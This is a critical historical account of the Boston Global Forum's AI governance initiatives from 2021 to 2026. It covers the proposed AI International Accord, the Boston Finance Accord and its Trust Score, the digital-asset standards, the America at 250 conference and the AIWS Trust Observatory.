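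The panel met on 19 February 2021, with the journalist and former US official Douglas Frantz as moderator. Choucri saw an opening because countries had not yet settled into opposing camps on AI. The difficulty, she said, was that governments do not really control the technology and that rules might discourage innovation. Merve Hickok, an AI ethicist, pressed for ways to hold governments and companies to account. Boston Global Forum's *World Leaders and Distinguished Thinkers at the first AI International Accord Panel* (2021) describes BGF as the first organisation to build a framework for an international accord on AI. That claim is doubtful, because a committee of the Council of Europe, which then had 47 member states, was already considering a protocol on AI and human rights in September 2020, when Peggy Valcke described its work at a BGF meeting.

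A roundtable on 28 April 2021 discussed Choucri's draft. The morning opened with the World Leader in AI World Society award for Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to the United States. Michael Dukakis Institute's *Ambassador Lambrinidis* confirms that he received it that day and joined the discussion. Lambrinidis grew up under the Greek dictatorship, which kept files on citizens, including his parents. This taught him that a government that watches and judges its citizens turns democracy upside down, because in a democracy the people judge the government. It also led him to expect that people would lose their freedom gradually and with their own consent. For example, cameras that police install to manage traffic or stop terrorists can later identify everyone at a protest. When answering the claim that the innocent have nothing to hide, he said, "If you have nothing to hide, you don't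 have a life!" His objection to governments judging citizens is also a strong argument against the Social Contract's plan to evaluate individuals, though he did not aim it at that document.

P. S. Raghavan, a former Indian ambassador who chaired his country's National Security Advisory Board, gave the most detailed response to the draft. According to the agenda, Michael Dukakis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence International Accord*, he was to explain how to win the support of democratic governments. Instead, he advised against limiting the accord to democracies in *Indian Ambassador Raghavan speaking at the AI International Accord Conference* (Raghavan, 2021). He argued that AI crosses borders easily, so a country left outside would have no reason not to use it against the members. He said membership should depend on whether a state is willing to keep to the rules, and gave Vietnam as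 an example of a state that is not called a democracy but respects international law. He also wanted exact conditions for imposing and lifting sanctions, given the recent record of countries that had imposed them alone.

Raghavan disagreed with the plan for a Democratic Alliance. In the version of the draft that BGF published a few weeks later, the enforcing body is a "World Alliance for Digital Governance". The change fits Raghavan's advice, though Choucri may have made it earlier.

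### What the accord would bind states to

Choucri's framework is a chapter in Nguyen's *Remaking the World* (2021), which BGF published with United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities. She starts from the view that the international community will not accept unrestricted use of AI, and that a total ban may be unreasonable for now. She models parts of the accord on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and on EU data protection law. She also adopts the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be careful with an innovation while its harms are still unknown. She refers to "five basic principles" but lists only four: fairness, accountability, precaution and ethics. She repeats this mistake in her later summary, *Framework for AI Global Accord*.

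At home, each state would have to carry out internationally agreed policies on AI, educate all citizens about it, design incentives for responsible use, and protect intellectual property without closing off public knowledge. With other states, it would support common goals, protect human rights, fight misinformation, recognise the Social Contract and help set up the alliance. National authorities would implement all of this in their own way, which Raghavan thought wise because even democracies balance rights and security differently.

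These duties are so broad that an inspector could not easily show that a state had broken them, for example by failing to "support" shared goals. Nguyen's introduction promises an accord that would prohibit destructive uses of AI, but Choucri's chapter lists no prohibited uses and omits the ban on autonomous weapons that BGF had asked of the G7 in 2018. The proposed scientific committee, which would independently review new AI systems, is more practical because it could start work before states had agreed on anything else.

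The chapter takes conflicting positions on enforcement. Under its proposals, companies would face penalties for noncompliance and support systems of sanctions, and the World Alliance would be the global authority over the accord. Yet near the end Choucri writes that punishments "do not work", because many technology firms are larger than most countries, and asks whom anyone would punish. She recommends building a broad base of support first. This approach seems more realistic, but it leaves the alliance little role in enforcement.

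Within months, BGF and the Club de Madrid founded the alliance in a much weaker form, as the Global Alliance for Digital Governance. They did so at a second joint meeting in September 2021, which Club de Madrid's *CdM BGF Policy Lab 2021 Final Report Annex* describes as a discussion of fundamental rights and the path towards an accord. According to Boston Global Forum's *Global Law and Accord on Artificial Intelligence and Digital*, the alliance "is not an organization" but a network for sharing resources, which BGF and AIWS coordinate. Such a network can spread ideas but cannot enforce an agreement. It is open to governments, companies, influencers and artists, among others.

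The accord fell behind schedule. A planning document from the Michael Dukakis Institute set 12 December 2021 as the day to announce it and listed the European Commission, the United States, Japan, Australia, India, Sweden and Latvia as potential partners. BGF held a symposium that day, titled "Framework for Global Law and Accord on AI and Digital". But Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action* (2022) shows that Choucri, the accord's main author, was still proposing that day, as a possible goal, that somebody nominate a team to negotiate a treaty.

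Norlén received the symposium's World Leader for Peace and Security Award, and Shinzo Abe also spoke, according to Boston Global Forum's *Honoring Speaker Andreas Norlen for the World Leader for Peace and Security* (2022). In the planning document, the award was reserved for someone who had contributed significantly to the accord. In his acceptance speech (*Keynote speech of Speaker of the Swedish Parliament, Andreas Norlén*), Norlén praised BGF for drawing attention to both the potential and the risks of AI.

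### The United Nations at 100

*Remaking the World* grew out of a 2019 conversation between Nguyen and Ramu Damodaran, the head of UN Academic Impact, about how to mark the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary. Nguyen suggested looking ahead to its hundredth, in 2045. BGF and UN Academic Impact launched a UN Centennial Initiative of roundtables and essays. BGF counted the April 2021 discussion of the accord as one of the initiative's roundtables.

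The book collects the results in 23 chapters. Many are older BGF papers, including the 7-Layer Model, or speeches by people BGF had honoured. Others are essays, such as Vike-Freiberga's on AI in the UN's next century and two by Pearl on causal reasoning. In his foreword, Dukakis expects some of the ideas to fall by the wayside, "and properly".

Damodaran clearly backed the project, and his office published some of the essays on its website, but the UN's name on the cover does not mean that the UN's member states approved it. They would have to negotiate any convention. Academic Impact had more than 1,400 member institutions in 2021. Universities join free of charge and have only to show support each year for one of its ten principles or one of the UN's development goals.

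### Ukraine, Harvard and ChatGPT

Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew attention away from the accord. On 29 April 2022 BGF honoured President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the people of Ukraine with the World Leader for Peace and Security Award. Oksana Markarova, Ukraine's ambassador to the United States, spoke in her keynote of 65 days of defence against "a brutal enemy" (Michael Dukakis Institute, *Setting the Stage for Global Harmony*). Norlén, the previous year's honouree, returned to speak and said that he had joined many others in condemning the invasion (Norlen, 2022, *Riksdag Speaker Andreas Norlen's Speech at 2022 The Conference Honoring President Zelensky*).

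BGF also resumed its events at Harvard, including a ceremony for Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, and an event on 2 November 2023 for Dukakis's ninetieth birthday, which fell the next day. BGF also honoured the Indian spiritual leader Amma in these years.

In 2023 BGF held a series of dialogues on how to govern AI, prompted by OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had just brought AI to a mass public. The dialogues led to Boston Global Forum's *BGF Framework for AI Governance* (2023), which reports that national approaches were converging on similar principles and practices. Part of it adapts Choucri's accord text from two years earlier, which BGF offers as evidence of its experts' foresight. Fairness, accountability, precaution and ethics apply to almost any machine as much as to chatbots, so a regulator could not work out from these principles alone what to demand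 of OpenAI before it released a new model. The year's programme ended with an online roundtable on "Natural AI" on 12 December.

### Did anyone adopt the texts?

The Social Contract sought recognition from the UN, governments and companies. Its strongest backing came from the Club de Madrid, whose report on the 2020 meeting called on the club's members and world leaders to endorse the contract and work to implement it. The club was hardly disinterested, since it had organised the meeting with BGF and two of its members had signed the contract. Its members are also out of office, so they can only lobby governments to adopt it.

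Several serving officials took part in the events, but mostly described their own work. At the 2020 meeting, Manuel Muñiz, Spain's secretary of state for global affairs, discussed his government's technology strategy, and Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD discussed the AI principles that its 37 member countries had already adopted. Lambrinidis, however, called exploring the Social Contract fundamental to international relations, according to the institute, though he was speaking at a ceremony in his own honour. Lagumdžija, a co-author of the contract, also promoted it outside BGF's events, at a meeting in April 2021, where he said he hoped it would lead to an international AI agency, according to Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021).

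BGF's and the club's accounts of these years do not name any government or international body that adopted the contract or the accord. BGF's later history of the contract, AI World Society's *2020 — Social Contract for the AI Age*, credits "world leaders" with launching it and calls it the foundation for later initiatives, giving as examples BGF's own projects, including the Boston Finance Accord.

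## What have the conferences of 2024 to 2026 been about?

BGF turned to new subjects while its international accord was still unsigned. It held five conferences at Loeb House between April 2024 and May 2026. The first two were about democracy, and the other three were about finance, digital assets and trust in AI.

### 2024: AI and democracy

The conference of 30 April 2024, "Governing the Future: AI, Democracy, and Humanity", was held in the afternoon instead of the usual morning. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office in 2022, was the year's World Leader in AI World Society. The agenda (Boston Global Forum, *Governing the Future*, 2024) set aside almost an hour for her speech on AI and public policy and a discussion with Thomas Patterson. Alex Pentland and two colleagues were to speak on generative AI for "pro-democracy" platforms. Nguyen and Nazli Choucri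 were to present a "Sovereign Data – Knowledge Platform for AI", which does not appear on the agendas of the next two conferences.

That autumn BGF began a series with a more combative title, "Strategies for Democracy to Win in the AI Battle". Nguyen opened the series in New York on 3 October by meeting Ehud Barak, a former prime minister of Israel, to discuss how democracies can compete with dictatorships in an AI economy. BGF promised a special report on Barak's ideas, but its account of the meeting describes none of them.

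The main event of the series followed on 25 November and honored President Emmanuel Macron of France with the World Leader for Peace and Security Award. The agenda (Boston Global Forum, 2024) lists an acceptance speech by Macron but doesn't specify whether he would give it in Cambridge or remotely. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Reports and papers* confirms that the ceremony took place and that Audrey Tang gave the keynote. Tang, a programmer and former digital minister of Taiwan, was by then the island's cyber ambassador and spoke on its use of AI for democracy. The agenda also lists a panel with Pentland, Daniela Rus of MIT, Taiwan's deputy digital minister Yi-Jing Lin and former US congressman Mark Kennedy.

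### April 2025: the Boston Finance Accord

Tang returned on 22 April 2025 to receive the World Leader in AI World Society award at the launch of the Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7. In the acceptance speech, printed in full in Boston Global Forum's *Honoring Audrey Tang*, Tang argued from Taiwan's experience that openness protects a society against manipulation, and said little about finance. Volunteers livestreamed the mass protests of 2014, which pushed the government towards "radical transparency", and during the pandemic an online map of mask supplies went live within 48 hours. Tang also said that 80 per cent of the issues discussed on vTaiwan, an online platform for public deliberation, had led to "decisive action". That figure does not show how often the government followed participants' recommendations. It would also be high if officials mostly sent the platform questions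 they were already prepared to settle.

Kennedy's keynote was about the rivalry between the United States and China, which he called "a contest between systems and values", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He proposed a "New Economic Alliance" of democracies that would avoid excessive export controls, promote trusted open-source AI models, share computing infrastructure with emerging markets and make AI central to economic policy abroad. Yet he wanted to include Vietnam, a one-party state, alongside Brazil and Kenya, so the alliance would have to rest on shared interests at least as much as on democracy.

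The accord itself, Boston Global Forum's *Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7* (2025), extends a similar text that BGF had adopted in Tokyo the month before. "AI governance" in the title mostly means government with the help of AI, available to citizens day and night. The main proposals are:

- Public money: by 2027 a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, records every transaction with public funds. AI adjusts budgets in real time.
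- Citizens: people use digital wallets to pay towards particular services, sit on juries that review the AI tools, and vote on a tenth of the budget of each pilot project.
- Audits: a "Boston Ethics Finance Protocol" sets common rules for auditing AI across the G7 and G20, so that firms cannot move to the country with the weakest ones. Certified firms receive a tax break of 5 per cent in G7 countries.
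- Disputes: AI proposes a settlement within 24 hours when people disagree about funding.
- Security: fifty centres modelled on FFRI, a Japanese cybersecurity company, detect threats with 99.9 per cent accuracy by 2028.

Several of these targets have no clear meaning. The accord calls for 90 per cent of AI decisions to be "bias-free" without defining bias, so two auditors could examine the same loans and reach opposite conclusions. The accuracy target is flawed because a system can meet it without detecting any attacks. If ten events in a million are attacks, a system that never raises an alarm is right 99.999 per cent of the time.

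The "Trust Score" is the accord's most developed measure. It rates a platform from 0 to 100 on transparency (T), user trust (U), ethical compliance (E) and reliability (R), and weights them as follows:

Trust Score = 0.3T + 0.3U + 0.2E + 0.2R

Under the accord, certified platforms should score "80+" by 2027. A platform with full marks for transparency, user trust and reliability but none for ethics would score exactly 80. A separate minimum for each part would prevent this, but the accord doesn't set any.

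It assigns tasks to governments, banks, technology firms, universities and citizens, but the only people listed as adopting it are the seven members of BGF's Board of Directors and three members of its executive board: Élisabeth Moreno, a former French minister; Yasuhide Nakayama, a former Japanese state minister; and Jeffrey Saviano of Harvard. Eight others are listed as "key contributors", among them Tang and Minoru Kiuchi, a serving Japanese minister. No government, regulator or bank appears as a signatory, and contributing to the text does not commit a government to it. The official version still contains drafting notes such as "enhanced by Comment 2", which suggests that nobody edited it closely before publication.

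The next step was the Boston Plurality Summit. BGF had announced in April that it would launch in the last quarter of 2025, but held it on 9 June as a 90-minute online meeting on a model for an "AIWS Bank". BGF later listed the bank's "launch" on 26 May among the year's milestones, although its post of that date, *Pioneering Bank and Finance Ecosystem Model* (2025), describes only a model. Weldon reported that Nakayama used the summit to propose an international body for cyber-defence, comparable to the Bank for International Settlements, through which central banks cooperate. There is no sign that anyone outside BGF has applied the accord.

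### November 2025: a spiritual leader and a standard for tokens

BGF held its next conference over two days in two buildings. On 3 November 2025, at the Harvard Faculty Club, the Indian spiritual leader Sri Sri Ravi Shankar received the World Leader for Peace and Security Award, which was then in existence for ten years. He said that governments spend heavily on security and very little on peace. When asked how he mediates in conflicts, he said he first listens and rebuilds trust, then has each side propose its own solution and works from the parts that overlap. Boston Global Forum's *Peace, Spirit, and AI* also records his view that AI can help people meditate but that intuitive wisdom has to come from human consciousness.

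The next morning, at Loeb House, Nguyen announced the AIWS Digital Asset Standards Initiative (DASI). Here, a digital asset can be almost any digital object of cultural, intellectual, economic or governmental value, such as a film or a log of government decisions. BGF planned to issue some of its own, including "World Leader Tokens" honouring its award recipients. Boston Global Forum's *BGF Conference Unveils AIWS Digital Asset Standards Initiative (DASI)* (2025) projected, without giving a calculation, that these tokens and related assets would generate $12–15 billion by 2030 for AIWS's non-profit work.

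The speakers were more cautious about the technology. Tarun Khanna of Harvard Business School said that trust in finance requires only knowing exactly whom you are dealing with and having a way to get redress. His example was India, where a public system of digital identity and payments has brought the cost of transactions close to zero. He warned against getting lost in the jargon of tokens and cryptocurrency. BGF presented the talk as support for DASI, but it supports building identity systems without tokens at least as well.

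Choucri said that people understand how AI can improve cybersecurity much better than how cyberattacks can compromise AI. Drawing on research at MIT, she added that automated processes now do more large-scale harm than malicious people. She also argued that ethics alone would not be enough to make AI do what people intend.

Pentland presented AI as a mediator. His team had built a system that listens to a group's conversation, summarises each view and points out common ground, but adds no facts or opinions. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Shared Wisdom*, groups that use it reach agreement "twice as effectively", though the summary does not explain what his team measured. In a project in Washington, D.C., residents said they wanted a personal AI agent to help them deal with the government. Pentland argued that such an agent needs a legal duty of loyalty to its user, like a lawyer's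 to a client, and was working on standards for this with Stanford Law School and Consumer Reports. This differs from the Social Contract he had signed in 2020, in which AI assistants help everyone comply with common standards, because an agent that is loyal to its user cannot also police that user.

BGF published the full text a month later. Under Boston Global Forum's *Digital Asset Standards Initiative (AIWS-DASI)* (2025), an asset earns certification in five steps:

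1. The creator discloses their identity, the asset's purpose and any use of AI.
2. Auditors check its ethics and technology, and store the result on a blockchain as "Proof-of-Ethics".
3. A panel scores its quality out of 100, with 30 points each for ethics and creativity, 25 for social impact and 15 for durability. The pass mark is 80.
4. A committee checks that the asset serves human dignity, culture and peace, and at least one recognised institution endorses it.
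5. A standards board votes, and the asset enters a public ledger.

The separate ethics check in the second step closes the gap in the Finance Accord's Trust Score, because a high mark for creativity cannot make up for a failed audit. But a blockchain also preserves false declarations, so the system depends on the auditors to catch them. The document promises "structural independence", but the auditors answer to a board that operates under BGF and AIWS. The first assets in line for certification were BGF's own, including a symphony and the award tokens. Before anybody had assessed the tokens, the document gave them as an example of its highest class, which is reserved for works of historic importance.

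DASI also bans assets made purely for speculation and states that price should not determine value. These rules are hard to reconcile with the billions BGF hoped to raise, since buyers would have to pay a great deal for tokens they had little chance of reselling at a profit. The text is addressed to artists, issuers, investors, governments and cultural institutions, and includes a plan for recognition by the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 by mid-2028. It has a foreword by Dukakis but no signatories, and no outside institution is known to have adopted it.

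### May 2026: America at 250

The conference of 1 May 2026, "America at 250: A Beacon for the AI Age", marked the 250th anniversary of the United States and launched a book of the same name by Dukakis and Nguyen. According to the agenda, Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026), the morning at Loeb House consisted of awards, one long panel and a declaration. Lunch at the Faculty Club followed, with a discussion of film and democracy.

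BGF gave its World Leader for Peace and Security Award to "the leaders of the United States and the American people". Jason Carter, a grandson of President Jimmy Carter, accepted it as a symbolic representative of the leaders, and Vint Cerf, the 2019 honouree for AI, did so by video for the people. BGF did not specify which leaders it meant, so the award could cover every president since Washington or only the administration then in office. No serving US official was on the programme. Previous awards went to named people for things they had done, so this one was closer to an anniversary tribute.

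A second honour, "America 250: AI Pioneers", went to fifty people. The conference's web page, Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026), sorts them into research, governance, medicine, business, education and security. The list includes the heads of leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and some of the industry's best-known critics. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are on it, and so is Shoshana Zuboff, whose work on "surveillance capitalism" is largely an attack on Google's business model. Some are famous for work outside AI, such as Jennifer Doudna for gene editing. The list also names a "Katharine Hicks" for defence policy, presumably Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense.

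BGF chose the fifty, but there is little evidence that most of them took part. The agenda lists only seven recipients. Five were to attend in person: Pentland, who sits on BGF's board; the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork; Regina Barzilay, who applies AI to cancer; Cynthia Breazeal, who builds social robots; and Herbert Lin, an expert on cybersecurity. Cerf and Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug-discovery company insitro, were to appear by video. Being one of the fifty is therefore not evidence that someone supports BGF or has even replied to it.

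Dwork accepted for the whole group and used her speech to explain differential privacy, a method she helped to invent. It adds random noise to the results of an analysis so that they reveal almost nothing about whether any one person's data was included. For any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of results may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, or a change of roughly 10 per cent. A study can still find that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can still use the finding against a smoker, but the insurer would have learned practically the same thing if that smoker had stayed out of the study. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *When a Nation Restricts a Model* reports that Dwork also described a choice between scaling AI responsibly and irresponsibly, and that she considered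 this choice a matter for democratic government.

### The panel on trust

The panel's subject was AIWS Trust Infrastructure. BGF had introduced the term that March in a white paper, *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), which places the infrastructure between a set of trust standards and a "Trusted Order". BGF calls the infrastructure "a practical architecture of trust", which adds little to the name. Its most concrete part is the AIWS Trust Rating, a scorecard for people who buy, regulate or deploy AI systems. BGF says the rating supports technical verification and "governance readiness", and a companion index will let the world compare performance.

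BGF had planned two panels. Boston Global Forum's *Distinguished Speakers at the America at 250 Conference* (2026), posted twelve days before the event, describes a second panel on trust in information, with the sociologist Sherry Turkle among its speakers. The final agenda has only one panel, without her. Lin's topic was influence operations, Barzilay's was AI in health care, and Breazeal's was social trust in intelligent machines. The institute's written report on the panel doesn't include their arguments, but it links to a video.

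Koller's talk is the exception. Its planned title included the phrase "trusted information ecosystems", but the institute's summary is about the design of AI models. She argued that current systems are good at turning one simple input into one output, whereas understanding a scene means relating many things at once, such as a dog, a frisbee, a beach and children building a sandcastle. The example is dated, because by 2026 ordinary AI models could easily describe such a picture, but her broader case for building relationships between variables into a model does not depend on it.

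### The Beacon Declaration and its partners

Ramu Damodaran, formerly of UN Academic Impact, was to present the declaration at the end of the morning. The text, Boston Global Forum's *Beacon Declaration and Process for the AI Age* (2026), is about a page long and announces two "pillars": Trust Infrastructure and AIWS Lumina, a cultural programme "grounded in Love, Creativity, and Nobility". The April list of speakers still had trust in information as the second pillar, so Lumina was a late addition.

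The declaration contains no rules for AI developers and no specific requests to governments. Most of its practical content concerns BGF's own position. Under it, BGF has "the leading role" and supplies the strategy and standards, which its partners carry out "in alignment". The aim is to make progress on both pillars by 2027, the tenth anniversary of AIWS.

The text names three partners. Boston Global Forum's *Japan, Vietnam, and Europe Join America in Advancing America at 250* (2026) describes what each would do:

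- Vietnam Report, a Vietnamese research company, would help develop the Trust Rating, the Trust Index and practical standards for Vietnam and Southeast Asia.
- LDP Global South, an initiative of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party led by Nakayama, would be a "strategic partner" for both pillars.
- Media Tenor, a media-analysis firm, would contribute its expertise in measuring reputation and public trust in Europe.

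Vietnam Report has the clearest task, but BGF gives no budget or deadline for any of the three. The post's title is also misleading, since the partners are two companies and a party initiative, not Japan, Vietnam and Europe. The agenda also lists commitments from the Vietnamese property company Dat Xanh and from Cao Tra Muc Nhan, but neither organisation is in the declaration.

The conference's declaration appears under two names. Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026), a post with the same title as the agenda, reports that the conference's leaders "adopted the Boston Declaration on America at 250". The post is dated 8 March, almost eight weeks before the event, yet describes it in the past tense, so its author probably wrote it in advance, using a working title for the declaration. The text BGF published after the conference is called the Beacon Declaration. BGF proclaimed a separate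 Boston Declaration, about putting the human person before AI, on 4 July 2026, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston*. That declaration's central principle is that final judgement and moral responsibility belong to human beings.

### Since May 2026

Two smaller events followed. BGF scheduled a roundtable at Harvard Business School for 13 May on Trust Infrastructure and VNPT, Vietnam's state-owned telecommunications group, and lists it among its past events. On 12 June, at the Interop technology show in Tokyo, BGF introduced a "Tokyo Compact" and launched the AIWS Trust Order, a framework based on values such as human dignity and human command. Boston Global Forum's *America at 250 and the Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026) names no government that joined it.

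As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of an event for December 12, the traditional date of Global Cybersecurity Day. BGF moved its end-of-year conference to November in 2024 and 2025.

The main product of the autumn was the founding framework of the AIWS Trust Observatory, an organisation meant to watch companies and governments that hold power over AI. BGF and AIWS published the framework on 27 September. The announcement in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS* mentions no conference or ceremony, so BGF seems to have released the framework only in writing.

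The Observatory would collect evidence through five "stations", called Behavior, Footprint, Consequence, Access and Insider. It would issue warnings at four levels, from "Watch" to "Critical Alert", each naming who must act and what they must do. A Commitment Register would record what every company and government has publicly promised about safety and compare those promises with their actions. A Blind Spot Map would list what outsiders cannot yet see and which disclosures or laws would reveal it.

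The register is the most promising of these tools. It needs no treaty or special access, since the promises and some of the conduct are public. The framework is more modest than the "global authority" BGF proposed in 2020, because the Observatory would rely on evidence and publicity instead of penalties. It would grade the strength of the evidence for every finding, base no public conclusion on confidential sources alone, and give those it observes a right of reply.

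They would also be barred from funding the Observatory. That rule doesn't cover BGF's other ties to the people the Observatory would be monitoring. Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are on the list of AI Pioneers, and in April Dukakis and Nguyen had written that BGF must "stand with" and support these pioneers. The Observatory is recruiting volunteers, and its first quarterly report is due at the end of January 2027.
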